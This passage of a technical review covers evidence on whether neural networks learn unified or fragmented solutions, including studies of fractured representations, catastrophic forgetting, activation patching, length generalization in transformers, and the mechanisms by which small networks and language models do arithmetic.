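A score of 1 means the learner also answered every prerequisite correctly. The students answered 79.6% of questions correctly, and 72.7% of those answers scored 1. The best of eight models, which has 80 billion parameters, answered 92.5% correctly, but only 48.16% of those answers scored 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 84.0% correctly, and 31.07% of those answers scored 1.

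A question had about 16 prerequisites on average, so these percentages need careful interpretation. If errors fell at random, the best model would get all 16 right about 29% of the time, and a student with 79.6% accuracy would do so less than 3% of the time. By this rough standard, the students' errors were very far from random. However, each model answered every question, while students did not attempt them all. If the human figure counts only attempted prerequisites, shorter lists explain some of the gap. The topic labels, which a language model assigned, are another source of error. A manual check found 317 of 400 questions labeled correctly, and on those 317 the gap was about the same, with 81.6% for students and 55.7% for the best model.

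Cui and colleagues also put worked examples of prerequisite topics into the prompt. These helped less than examples of the same skill or of similar questions, and one model did slightly worse than with no examples. They conclude that the models rely more on matching patterns than on building up from prerequisites. That may be right, but an adult who already knows how to add fractions would not get much better at algebra from seeing it done again either.

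They also report that stronger students knew nearly everything that weaker students knew, whereas GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overlapped much less. They pooled the students into three ability groups and counted a question as known if a group's average accuracy on it was above 50%. Pooling hides individual students' slips, but nothing comparable hid the slips of a single model.

### Testing representations: two networks that draw the same skull

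In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks with identical outputs and proposed that standard training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations." A representation is fractured if the network splits the information behind one concept into disconnected pieces and uses them in different contexts. It is entangled if features that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a "unified factored representation," in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. Fracture is close to what this report calls fragmented procedures, while entanglement is a separate problem.

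Each network in Kumar and colleagues' study draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. The picture shows the network's response to every input in its domain, and researchers can draw the activity of each internal unit as a picture too. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring, without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into standard layers, gave a copy random starting weights (the adjustable numbers), and used gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, to train the copy to reproduce the skull. The skulls drawn by the two networks look identical.

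Inside the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and particular units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. The units in the gradient-trained network showed an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth and changing another made it wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the gradient-trained network, such changes distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry.

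Quus and plus give different answers to some sums, but these two networks agree on every pixel, so no behavioral test within the picture could tell them apart. The experiment shows that the networks respond differently when altered. It can't show that a fractured network generalizes worse, because there are no unseen inputs for it to fail on.

The comparison is also limited to three pictures and small, simple networks, and the researchers mostly judged order and disorder by eye. They chose which weight changes to display, although they tried to show both networks at their best and published the rest. The two skulls also had different histories. People had selected the evolved one's ancestors over many generations, and its network grew from a simple one. When an earlier experiment used the same kind of evolution to reach a fixed target picture, the resulting networks were more bloated than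 the originals, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

Applying the idea to language models is a conjecture. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. They call GPT-3's error clear evidence of fracture. The error shows that the type of object affected the answer, but it doesn't establish fracture, because a single adding mechanism would make the same error if it received wrong numbers from sentences about animals.

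### Consequences for later training

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference affects what happens when training continues. In catastrophic forgetting, new training destroys what a network learned before. Their simplest experiment used the function y = |x|, which a network can compute as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

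The researchers built one network by hand around this formula and trained others to fit the same function by gradient descent. They then trained each network only on positive values of x, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again 20 times, and tested it on negative values. The hand-built network had forgotten much less, as long as the slope changed in small steps. Its advantage disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't share the symmetry. The Picbreeder networks gave similar results. They kept most of the picture when trained on a coherent change, such as opening the skull's mouth, but every network did worse when the researchers painted an X on one side of the skull.

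The hand-built network is valuable evidence because its unity comes from its construction and not from anyone's impression of its units. Still, a thoroughly fragmented network could pass the forgetting test. Consider one that computes

y = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

with separate weights a and b, both equal to 1. Training on positive x changes only a. When the slope returns to 1, so does a, and the negative side is intact because b never moved. Resistance to forgetting therefore mainly shows that a network is not entangled. A more direct test of unity would be to lower the slope for positive x and see whether it also falls for negative x.

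Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to bring about regular representations through training. They added a second network that tries to compress the first network's internal activity and then reconstruct it. Irregular activity is harder to compress, so they trained the first network to minimize

total loss = task error + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. They applied this to division modulo 97, a task on which a small transformer first memorizes the training problems and generalizes to the rest only much later, a delay known as grokking. In a typical run with standard settings, the transformer took about 79,000 steps to solve 99% of the unseen problems. With the added pressure, the median run of the fastest version needed about a twelfth as many.

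This experiment connects regularity with generalization more directly than the skulls do. But the count leaves out the training of the second network, and the ordinary transformer also found the rule eventually. Every problem in the task also follows one rule, so the experiment doesn't show which rule the pressure would favor if two equally regular ones fit the training data.

There is also evidence that standard training can produce orderly representations without help. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers to predict sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each symbol in a sequence combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data marked the parts. Each process needs three numbers to describe its state, one of which is redundant. A network could represent every combination of states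 jointly, or represent each process on its own:

joint: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

separate: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the network's activity. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still compressed to about ten dimensions early in training, but they expanded later if the noise was heavy.

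Shai and colleagues present this as a reason for optimism in reply to Kumar and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. The number of dimensions can show whether a network keeps independent processes apart, which is the "factored" half of the ideal, but not whether it reuses one mechanism wherever the same rule applies, which is the "unified" half. Three of the five processes were of the same type. The networks may have used one mechanism for all three, as a unified network might, or they may have learned the same process three times.

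### Testing mechanisms: ablation and swapping

A network may contain information it doesn't use to produce its answers, so researchers have to intervene to find out what it uses. In an ablation, they disable part of the network, for instance by setting that part's activity to zero or to its average, and see which answers change. In a swap, often called activation patching, they run the network on two prompts and copy the internal state at one place in the first run into the same place in the second. If the second run's answer changes to match what was copied, the rest of the network uses the information in that state.

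In an invented example, two models both answer 7 to "3 pens and 4 pens" and 5 to "2 ducks and 3 ducks." One uses a single adder for all objects, and the other uses separate adders for stationery and for animals. Disabling the part that adds pens would distinguish them, because it would also disrupt duck sums in the first model but not in the second.

| Intervention | Single adder | Separate adders |
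|---|---|---|
| Disable the part that adds pens, then ask about ducks | The model can no longer add the ducks | The model still answers 5 |
| Copy that part's output for the pens, 7, into the same place while the model adds ducks | The model answers 7 | The model still answers 5 |

Either test can mislead when used alone. Suppose the models with separate adders use a common part to read numbers. Disabling this part would ruin both sums and make the adders look like one. Researchers can control for this by checking that the model can still repeat the numbers it was given. The opposite error occurs when a spare component takes over from the disabled one and hides its role. A swap is more specific because it should produce one particular wrong answer, but the copied state may include information besides the total, such as the word "pens."

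The results also hold only for the kinds of input the researchers tested. A model that uses the same mechanism to add pens and ducks might not use it to add sums of money. Claims about mechanisms need this sort of evidence, including claims that a language model reuses one addition mechanism for different kinds of question or that small networks can learn to sort in two different ways.

### When the tests disagree

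The last digit of the sum could be read from the fine-tuned Llama model's internal representations, but the model still got longer sums wrong. It may have represented the digit without using it, or used the digit and failed elsewhere. Swapping in the representation of a different digit and checking whether the answer changes could help decide between these explanations.

Barman and colleagues found another disagreement when they gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it recorded the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result, so its recorded steps led to 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460, which the recorded procedure could not have produced. The model can add but can't follow the rule, and grading only its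 steps or only its answers would miss one of these facts.

Lehman and Stanley also point out that several unified solutions usually fit the same data. For example, the function |x| is identical to a triangle wave that repeats every two units when x is between −1 and 1, but at x = 2, |x| is 2 and the wave is 0. A network could apply either rule consistently, so a perfect score for unity would not show which one it had learned.

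### Choosing the measure before seeing the result

Researchers who turn one of these tests into a unity score, such as the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted answer, have to decide which layers to examine, which prompts to use and what counts as a high score. If they make those choices after seeing which networks generalized, they can nearly always find a version of the score that matches those results.

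If five of ten networks generalize and five do not, a meaningless score has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all five successes above all five failures, since there are 252 ways to pick five networks out of ten. If researchers try 200 unrelated meaningless scores, the chance that at least one gives a perfect ranking is about 55%. That score would seem to explain generalization completely but would not help predict whether another network generalizes. In practice, the scores researchers try resemble each other, which lowers this chance, but a ranking seldom needs to be perfect to look convincing, which raises the chance of being misled.

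The same thing can happen without any calculation if researchers look inside a network that failed, find something untidy and call it fragmented. Large networks contain plenty that looks untidy, even when they succeed.

A fair test would start with many networks that have the same training score and differ only in their seeds. Before testing the networks in new situations, the researchers would fix the definition of the unity score, compute it using only the kinds of input seen in training, and record which networks they expect to generalize the rule further. They should also compare their predictions with those of a method like Brown and Young's, which uses only the training history. If the training histories are identical, such a method would predict the same behavior for every seed, so a unity score could improve on it by predicting any real differences between the seeds.

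## Solutions that do and do not extend to longer inputs

The simplest such test is to train networks on short inputs and then give them longer ones. Success on the longer inputs is called length generalization. The rule for sorting numbers is the same for a list of 100 as for a list of 16, so nobody can dispute which answer the trainers intended. A program can generate and grade as many lists as the researchers want. They can also increase the length gradually to measure how far beyond the training lengths a solution still works.

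A network that has learned the right rule can still fail the test on a long input, as the long sums in the previous section illustrated. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, trained small transformers to follow a state through a series of actions and write down each intermediate state. Transformers draw information from other positions in the input through attention, which gives each position a weight. When exactly one action led from any given state to any other, the networks solved problems much longer than those in training. When the actions were permutations, many of which move an object to the same place, the networks succeeded only up to a fixed multiple of the training length, because irrelevant steps took up part of the attention. The networks had learned the individual steps in both tasks, so the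 limit in the second was a capability failure and not a sign of a wrong rule.

### Which tasks extend

By 2023 it was clear that transformers could extend some tasks to longer inputs and not others, but there was no general account of which. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed one based on RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops and permits only simple operations on positions, such as stepping to the next one. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. They conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably extend to longer inputs under three conditions:

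1. A single transformer can represent the rule for inputs of every length.
2. The rule has a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

The third condition would have ruled out the subtraction textbooks in which "borrow from the leftmost column" fit every example.

Zhou and colleagues compared four tasks that they could write short programs for with three that they could not. Networks trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers did so almost perfectly in sequences of 100. Networks trained to copy sequences could also copy longer ones if all the symbols were different, but not if the sequence consisted of two symbols that kept repeating. When all the symbols are different, a network can look in the original sequence for the symbol it has just written and copy the next one,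 a mechanism called an induction head, but when symbols repeat it has to keep track of exact positions. On plain addition and on parity (whether a string contains an even number of ones), the networks did no better than chance once inputs were five or more symbols longer than in training.

In one experiment, the training data fit two rules, and the architecture determined which one the network learned. The task was to check whether all 20 bits of an input were ones, but the last five were always ones in training, so checking only the first 15 worked just as well. When the researchers put zeros among the last five bits, the network got every answer right. An earlier theory, which measured simplicity by the degree of a polynomial, predicted that the network would ignore those bits. But for a transformer, looking for a zero anywhere takes one line of RASP-L, and ignoring five positions takes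 extra work. The network's success was in a sense luck, because if the trainers had wanted a rule about only the first 15 bits, the same network would have been wrong on every new input that contained a zero.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged gaps in the conjecture. Finding the shortest program that fits a set of data is probably intractable, so they could not say in advance how much diversity is enough. They also did not claim that a trained network contains anything like the program. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues doubted that a task is easy to learn just because a short program solves it. They expected a large, randomly initialized transformer to mix many computations chaotically, at least until it found one worth strengthening, so training might not find a short program even if one exists.

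Later theorists replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a more precisely defined language built around counting. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared its predictions with those of six other theories. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 32 elements and tested them on up to 256. C-RASP correctly predicted whether the transformers would extend to longer inputs on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory, but always answering "no" would have been right on 10. One of its errors was on the induction head, which C-RASP cannot express efficiently but which some of the small transformers learned and extended to longer inputs.

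That comparison also counted a task as a success if at least one of 135 networks (27 designs with five seeds each) learned it. Only one network learned balanced brackets nested to any depth. C-RASP correctly predicted that a transformer could learn this task, but the same prediction about each individual network would have been wrong for 134 of them.

### How long the training examples need to be

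The quus argument has less force when the learner is a network of limited size. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied transformers with fixed precision, meaning that each internal number can take only a limited set of values, and without any encoding of position. They proved that if two such transformers give the same outputs on every string of up to C symbols, they give the same outputs on every string of any length. C is the smaller of two quantities:

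C₀ = r · [L_s · D_s · |F|^(d_s + 1) + L_t · D_t · |F|^(d_t + 1)] + 1

C₁ = (r · L_s + |Σ|)! / [(r · L_s)! · |Σ|!]

The subscript s marks the trained network, and t marks a network that computes the intended rule. L is the number of layers, D is the width, and d is the size of each attention head. |F| is the number of values an internal number can take, |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and r is a constant tied to the number format.

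The proof works because such a network can never return to a state it has left, so it passes through a chain of states of limited length. The same is true of two networks reading the same string, considered together. If they give different outputs on any string, they also do so on one short enough to pass through the chain once. For example, one network might detect at least four alternating blocks of a's and b's, and another at least five. They give the same output on every string of up to three letters but different outputs on "abab".

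For this class of networks, a finite record can determine the intended rule if some network in the class can compute it. But the record has to include every string up to length C, and C may be very large. With 8-bit numbers and attention heads of size 64, the term |F|^(d + 1) in the first formula is 256⁶⁵, which has 157 digits. The second formula can give a smaller value, but Henry and colleagues concede that their constants are too large for realistic numerical predictions. If the record only covers strings shorter than C, several rules may still fit it, and the theorem does not predict which of them training will find.

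*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the limit on precision matters a great deal. It proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program for C-RASP programs of depth two, and so for the more expressive transformers that correspond to them. Such programs can encode equations in whole numbers, and a program accepts some string exactly when its equations have a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide in general whether such equations have a solution. A sufficient length exists for every program size, but it grows faster than any computable function. For fixed precision, the paper shows that the length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and that in the worst case a learner needs an example that long.

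The more practical result of Henry and colleagues is that using longer examples can greatly reduce the number needed, because long examples contain events that are rare in short ones. Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and C is 10. In the worst case, only one random ten-letter string in 1,024 runs through the whole chain, whereas more than half of all twenty-letter strings do. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of examples that the guarantee requires by a factor of at least 512. Longer examples also greatly reduced the number needed in experiments with ordinary training, where the researchers kept only networks with perfect training accuracy.

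### Two ways to sort

Rare events also explain the results of the most informative experiment on this subject, which comes close to the fair test described in the previous section. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort randomly ordered lists of 16 different whole numbers from smallest to largest. Each layer had one attention head, and the networks received no information about position. One attention layer is enough for this task, so the second was spare. The networks saw the training lists in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They reached 100% accuracy early in a training run of 60,000 steps.

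Gatmiry and colleagues then disabled the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted perfectly, others got almost every list wrong, and hardly any fell in between. The researchers call the first kind single-stage and the second kind two-stage. The two-stage networks remained almost perfect on longer lists, up to the longest possible, while the single-stage networks failed.

Which kind of solution emerged depended on the starting weights. With numbers from 1 to 128 and random starting weights of scale 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 seeds produced two-stage solutions. When the researchers raised the second layer's scale to 0.013, all 100 did. When they instead raised the first layer's to 0.012, none did. They suggest that the layer with larger starting weights receives larger adjustments and develops first, so a strong first layer may solve the task before the second becomes useful.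 A wider range of numbers, which made the task harder, favored two-stage solutions, while a wider network favored single-stage ones, which fail on long lists. With numbers from 1 to 256, every network of width 32 became two-stage and none of width 80 did.

The longer lists are harder because their numbers lie closer together. If a list holds K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbors in the sorted order is

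average gap = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

With N = 128, this is 129/17, or about 7.6, for a training list of 16 numbers and 129/65, or about 2, for a list of 64. The share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N. The last column below gives the average number of sets of four consecutive numbers, such as 41, 42, 43 and 44, that a list contains.

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 | Runs of four consecutive numbers |
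|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (training) | 7.6 | 12.5% | 0.02 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 25% | 0.4 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 50% | 7.4 |
| 128 | 1.0 | 100% | 125 |

One in eight gaps in training has size 1, but crowding is rare. A run of four turns up about once in 50 training lists, compared with several times in a typical list of 64. A network can therefore have excellent training accuracy and still handle crowded lists badly.

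To find the next number, the attention layer in each single-stage network spreads its weight over several numbers slightly larger than the current one, and later parts of the network pick one of these candidates. In one comparison, the average number of candidates was 3.6 at the training length and 8.7 on lists eight times as long. In the first layer of the two-stage network, the averages at those lengths were about 1.5 and 3.1.

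Two-stage networks divide the work between their layers according to the gap between the current number and the next. When the gap is very small, the first layer can usually find the next number alone, and most of these networks still get such cases right with the second attention layer disabled. When the gap is large, the second layer takes over. Experiments that forced each layer's attention onto a wrong number confirmed this. At a gap of 20, misdirecting the first layer's direct contribution almost never changed the answer, while misdirecting the second layer almost always did. At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to supply a rough upper limit, and the second searches between the current number and that limit.

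The two-stage networks extended to longer inputs after training at one fixed length. Zhou and colleagues' counting networks did not extend at all after such training, but unlike the two-stage networks, they received position information and could learn a solution that depended on it.

### Finding the minimum

Networks that use all their layers do not always extend better to longer inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues gave the same architecture a second task, finding the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Again some networks used the second attention layer and others did not, but this time those that did not extended better.

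The two kinds of solution fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks do badly when many numbers lie close to the minimum, while single-stage networks are worse at lists with duplicates. Attention scores suggest why duplicates are difficult. If the minimum has score a₁ and each of n copies of the next smallest number has score a₂, the minimum receives more weight than all the copies together only if

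e^(a₁) > n · e^(a₂), which means a₁ − a₂ > ln n

Ten copies require a margin of about 2.3. In long lists, crowding near the minimum matters more. Going from 16 numbers to 128 shrinks the typical spacing from about 240 to about 32, but the chance that the second-smallest number has a copy is still only about 3%. Longer lists therefore expose the two-stage networks' weakness far more often than the single-stage networks' weakness.

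A third task, paying out a sum by always taking the largest coin that fits, gave results like those for sorting, but the split between the two kinds of network was less clear and the link to length generalization was weaker.

### Is either solution unified?

The single-stage sorter appears to have a unified concept, because it handles every gap in the same way. The two-stage sorter looks more like fragmented procedures, with one layer for close neighbors and another for distant ones. If so, the hypothesis that unified solutions extend further holds for finding the minimum but not for sorting.

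A defender of the hypothesis could instead say that the single-stage sorter never learned "find the next larger number," only an approximation that works at ordinary gaps, and that the two-stage sorter has one procedure whose parts exchange information. Both descriptions of the sorters are reasonable, but applying the second one to finding the minimum would wrongly predict that the two-stage networks extend to longer inputs than the single-stage ones. The previous section warned against choosing a description for each task after seeing the result.

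After a slight change in architecture, counting stages also fails to predict whether a solution extends to longer lists. With two attention heads per layer, Gatmiry and colleagues obtained sorting networks that did not need their second layer, and all of them extended. Even one-layer networks with two heads extended. In networks with four layers and one head per layer, every solution that used more than one layer extended. The large difference between the two sorting solutions is therefore specific to one small design, and nobody has shown that it occurs in large models trained on natural data.

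Whether a solution covers the cases that become common in longer inputs explains more of these results, including both sorting and minimum-finding, and researchers can test this explanation without long inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 256, then tested them on 32 consecutive numbers, an input with an expected frequency in training of about 10⁻³⁹. Two-stage networks sorted these lists perfectly, while single-stage networks scored 0.89. Since the lists were no longer than those in training, only the crowding of the numbers can explain the errors. After training on lists of 64, even single-stage networks sorted consecutive numbers perfectly, but they could no longer jump across gaps as wide as networks trained on lists of 32 could.

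This is somewhat circular. The longest lists consist entirely of consecutive numbers, so a network that fails on short runs of them has in effect already failed part of the final test. The approach also requires knowing what will become common. A one-line formula gives the answer for sorting, but the designers of a general assistant have no such formula for the requests it will receive. And the researchers identified crowding as the cause after seeing which networks failed.

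Measurements inside the network might still help predict which networks extend to longer inputs. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained on lists of four numbers, some two-stage networks extended to much longer lists than others. Those whose first layer put more attention on the input list when the gap was 1 did better on lists of 256 numbers, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers measured this attention at the training length, so it could predict performance on longer lists, but they still need to test it on networks whose results they don't yet know.

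Better evidence that a network can reuse one computation comes from looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained two designs to follow chains of up to 11 relations between entities, such as from a person to an employer to a city. In one design, each relation not yet used had an internal marker that used relations lacked. The researchers measured this marker on relations 5 to 11, then replaced the internal state of the fourteenth relation in a longer chain with that of a used relation. Accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the marker back restored it to 93.8%, the same as in the unmodified network. The network evidently used the same mechanism to select relations in chains longer than those it was trained on.

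This supports the hypothesis, with two qualifications. The network became unreliable on much longer chains because its internal signals degraded and errors accumulated. Liang and colleagues also found that both designs could solve long problems correctly without consistently representing the intermediate steps, so a network that extends to longer inputs has not necessarily learned the computation its trainers intended.

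### Diverse examples and positional shortcuts

None of the failures in sorting looks like goal misgeneralization, because a single-stage network that skips a number on a crowded list isn't competently doing something else. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a copying task that comes closer, because the wrong solution to that task is a coherent rule.

In this task, a trigger symbol appears twice in a sequence, and the network has to output the symbol that followed its first appearance. The general solution is an induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the next symbol. But every training sequence had the same number of irrelevant symbols before the first trigger as between the two triggers, so the answer was always at the midpoint of the sequence. A network could reach 100% training accuracy by copying from the midpoint without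 using the trigger. When the two stretches differ in length, this shortcut copies an irrelevant symbol.

Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of lengths in training determines which solution the network learns. If qₗ is the share of sequences in which each stretch has ℓ irrelevant symbols, they measure variety by

R = max(qₗ / ℓ) / Σ(qₗ / ℓ)

R is 1 if all training sequences have the same length. It falls to about 0.14 if ℓ is spread evenly from 10 to 19, and to about 0.04 if the range is 10 to 109. The network learns the induction head when R is below a threshold, and fails on some of the new sequences when R is above a slightly higher threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger symbols.

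This is because different sets of examples strengthen each solution. Sequences of the same length all strengthen the same positional link, so mixing lengths divides the support for the shortcut among many links. The link between a trigger and its successor is the same at every length, so mixing lengths doesn't divide its support. Using more trigger symbols does divide the support for the general rule, so lengths must vary more for the network to learn it. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network after a single training step on each of its two sets of weights, but experiments with ordinary training showed a similar transition.

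Both solutions to this task are single mechanisms that apply one rule to every input, so even a perfect measure of unity would not have distinguished them. The variety of the training data distinguished them, as it did in CoinRun when the coin's position was changed in 2% of levels.

Varied training examples help only if they include the cases that matter. Zhou and colleagues found this in networks trained to add, with digits labeled so that the networks could match up the columns. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, because a column passes on a carry from its neighbor only when its own digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Networks that trained on random sums and wrote their answers in the usual order extended to longer random sums, but not to sums like 381 + 619, where the carry runs through every column. When the researchers made all chain lengths equally common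 in training, networks extended to these sums too. The researchers had to know beforehand that carries were the difficulty, since adding more random sums would have supplied few long chains.

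## How language models do arithmetic

A network trained only to add has one rule to learn, but a language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text, where sums appear in prices, dates, recipes and homework. It could learn one method of adding and use it everywhere, or learn separate methods for different contexts. Researchers can now look inside models with billions of parameters to find out which they do, using techniques first developed on much smaller networks.

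### Addition on a circle

Many of those small networks learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number p and keeping the remainder. Adding hours on a clock works this way, with p = 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Each hour is 30° on the dial, so 10 o'clock is at 300° and 3 hours add 90°. The total, 390°, is a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1.

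Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer had learned much the same method. They used p = 113 and trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network places each number on a circle, adds the two angles, and then scores every candidate answer c. Leaving out the weight of each circle, the score is

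score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each k is a separate circle, on which counting from 0 to 113 goes around k times. The network used five of them, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one circle, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, because eight steps almost complete one turn. If all five circles count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 against 5 for the right one. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

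During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the answers. Over the next 8,000 passes the circular mechanism grew, but the network still failed on pairs it had not seen. Then it lost the memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The cause seems to be weight decay, a steady pressure toward smaller weights, which favors the circular mechanism because it needs less weight than thousands of memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never generalized.

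A long list of memorized answers is the extreme case of fragmented procedures, so this network went from fragmented to unified while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. Measurements inside the network revealed the change thousands of passes before any test of behavior did. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to track only because they had already analyzed the finished network, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes as the usual practice. Nanda and colleagues also concede that they could not have predicted when the change would happen.

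### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that small changes in a network's design lead to a different algorithm. They called the method of adding angles the clock and the alternative the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 10 and 3, 12 and 1, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the center. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which slice of the pizza the midpoint falls in.

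This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint is the same even though the sums, 8 and 10, are different. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got them all right.

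McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later doubted that these are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they compared both to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which certain sets of remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, they argue, each neuron (a single internal unit) is active for a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is where all the sets overlap. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. They predicted that networks with more than one hidden layer, or with learned representations of the input numbers, need a number of circles that grows only with the logarithm of p. Their experiments on such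 networks, including clocks and pizzas, matched this prediction. The simplest networks, which have neither feature, use about p/2 circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analyzed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the pizza's disc of midpoints in the clock network as well. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons that share a frequency. They concluded that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice. One design, however, kept the two numbers' points side by side instead of adding them, and its representations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

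*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition that found the circles, and their existence is not disputed. Researchers disagree about how much detail two networks must share to count as using the same algorithm. Anyone scoring networks for unity has to settle this first, because the same pair of networks can count as one solution or two depending on the standard.

### Many narrow rules

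In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) report that language models use a less tidy mechanism. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B. By swapping activity between prompts, they found that about 200 neurons in each of Llama3-8B's last 16 layers, or roughly 1.5% of each layer, mattered for a given operation. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68 = 158, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one input, such as the first number being even, and pass it on to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics."

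None of these neurons can pick out 158 alone, but several neurons with overlapping rules can. In an invented example, one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 130 to 160, and a third to every number that ends in 8. Only 158 gets three points. The real model has hundreds of such rules and gives them different weights, so it can still reach the right answer when some are missing or wrong.

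To check that the model relies on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues grouped the neurons by rule and disabled one group at a time. Accuracy on the sums that fit the group's rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other sums. The model still answered many of the affected sums correctly because other rules also supported the right answer. The researchers then disabled, for each sum, neurons from every group whose rule applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

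The paper also reports that the arithmetic circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but the circuit includes the attention heads that carry the numbers to the place where the answer forms, as well as the narrow rules. The researchers measured performance by how strongly the model favored the right answer on sums it could already do. They also devised the neuron types themselves after looking at many neurons. They found that 91% of the important neurons fit some type, but a neuron needed only a 60% match to count. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imposing human categories on the model.

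Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong, but together they supported the right answer slightly less. If the rules were fragments with gaps between them, we would expect the opposite, with the model failing where few rules apply. All the numbers were below about 1,000, so this comparison does not show what happens beyond the range the rules cover. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 1,158.

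The bag of rules also developed differently from the circular mechanism. In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers found some of the final rules at the earliest stage they examined, about a sixth of the way through training, and the rest appeared steadily after that. They saw no sign that a different mechanism did the arithmetic at any of these stages.

### From August to February

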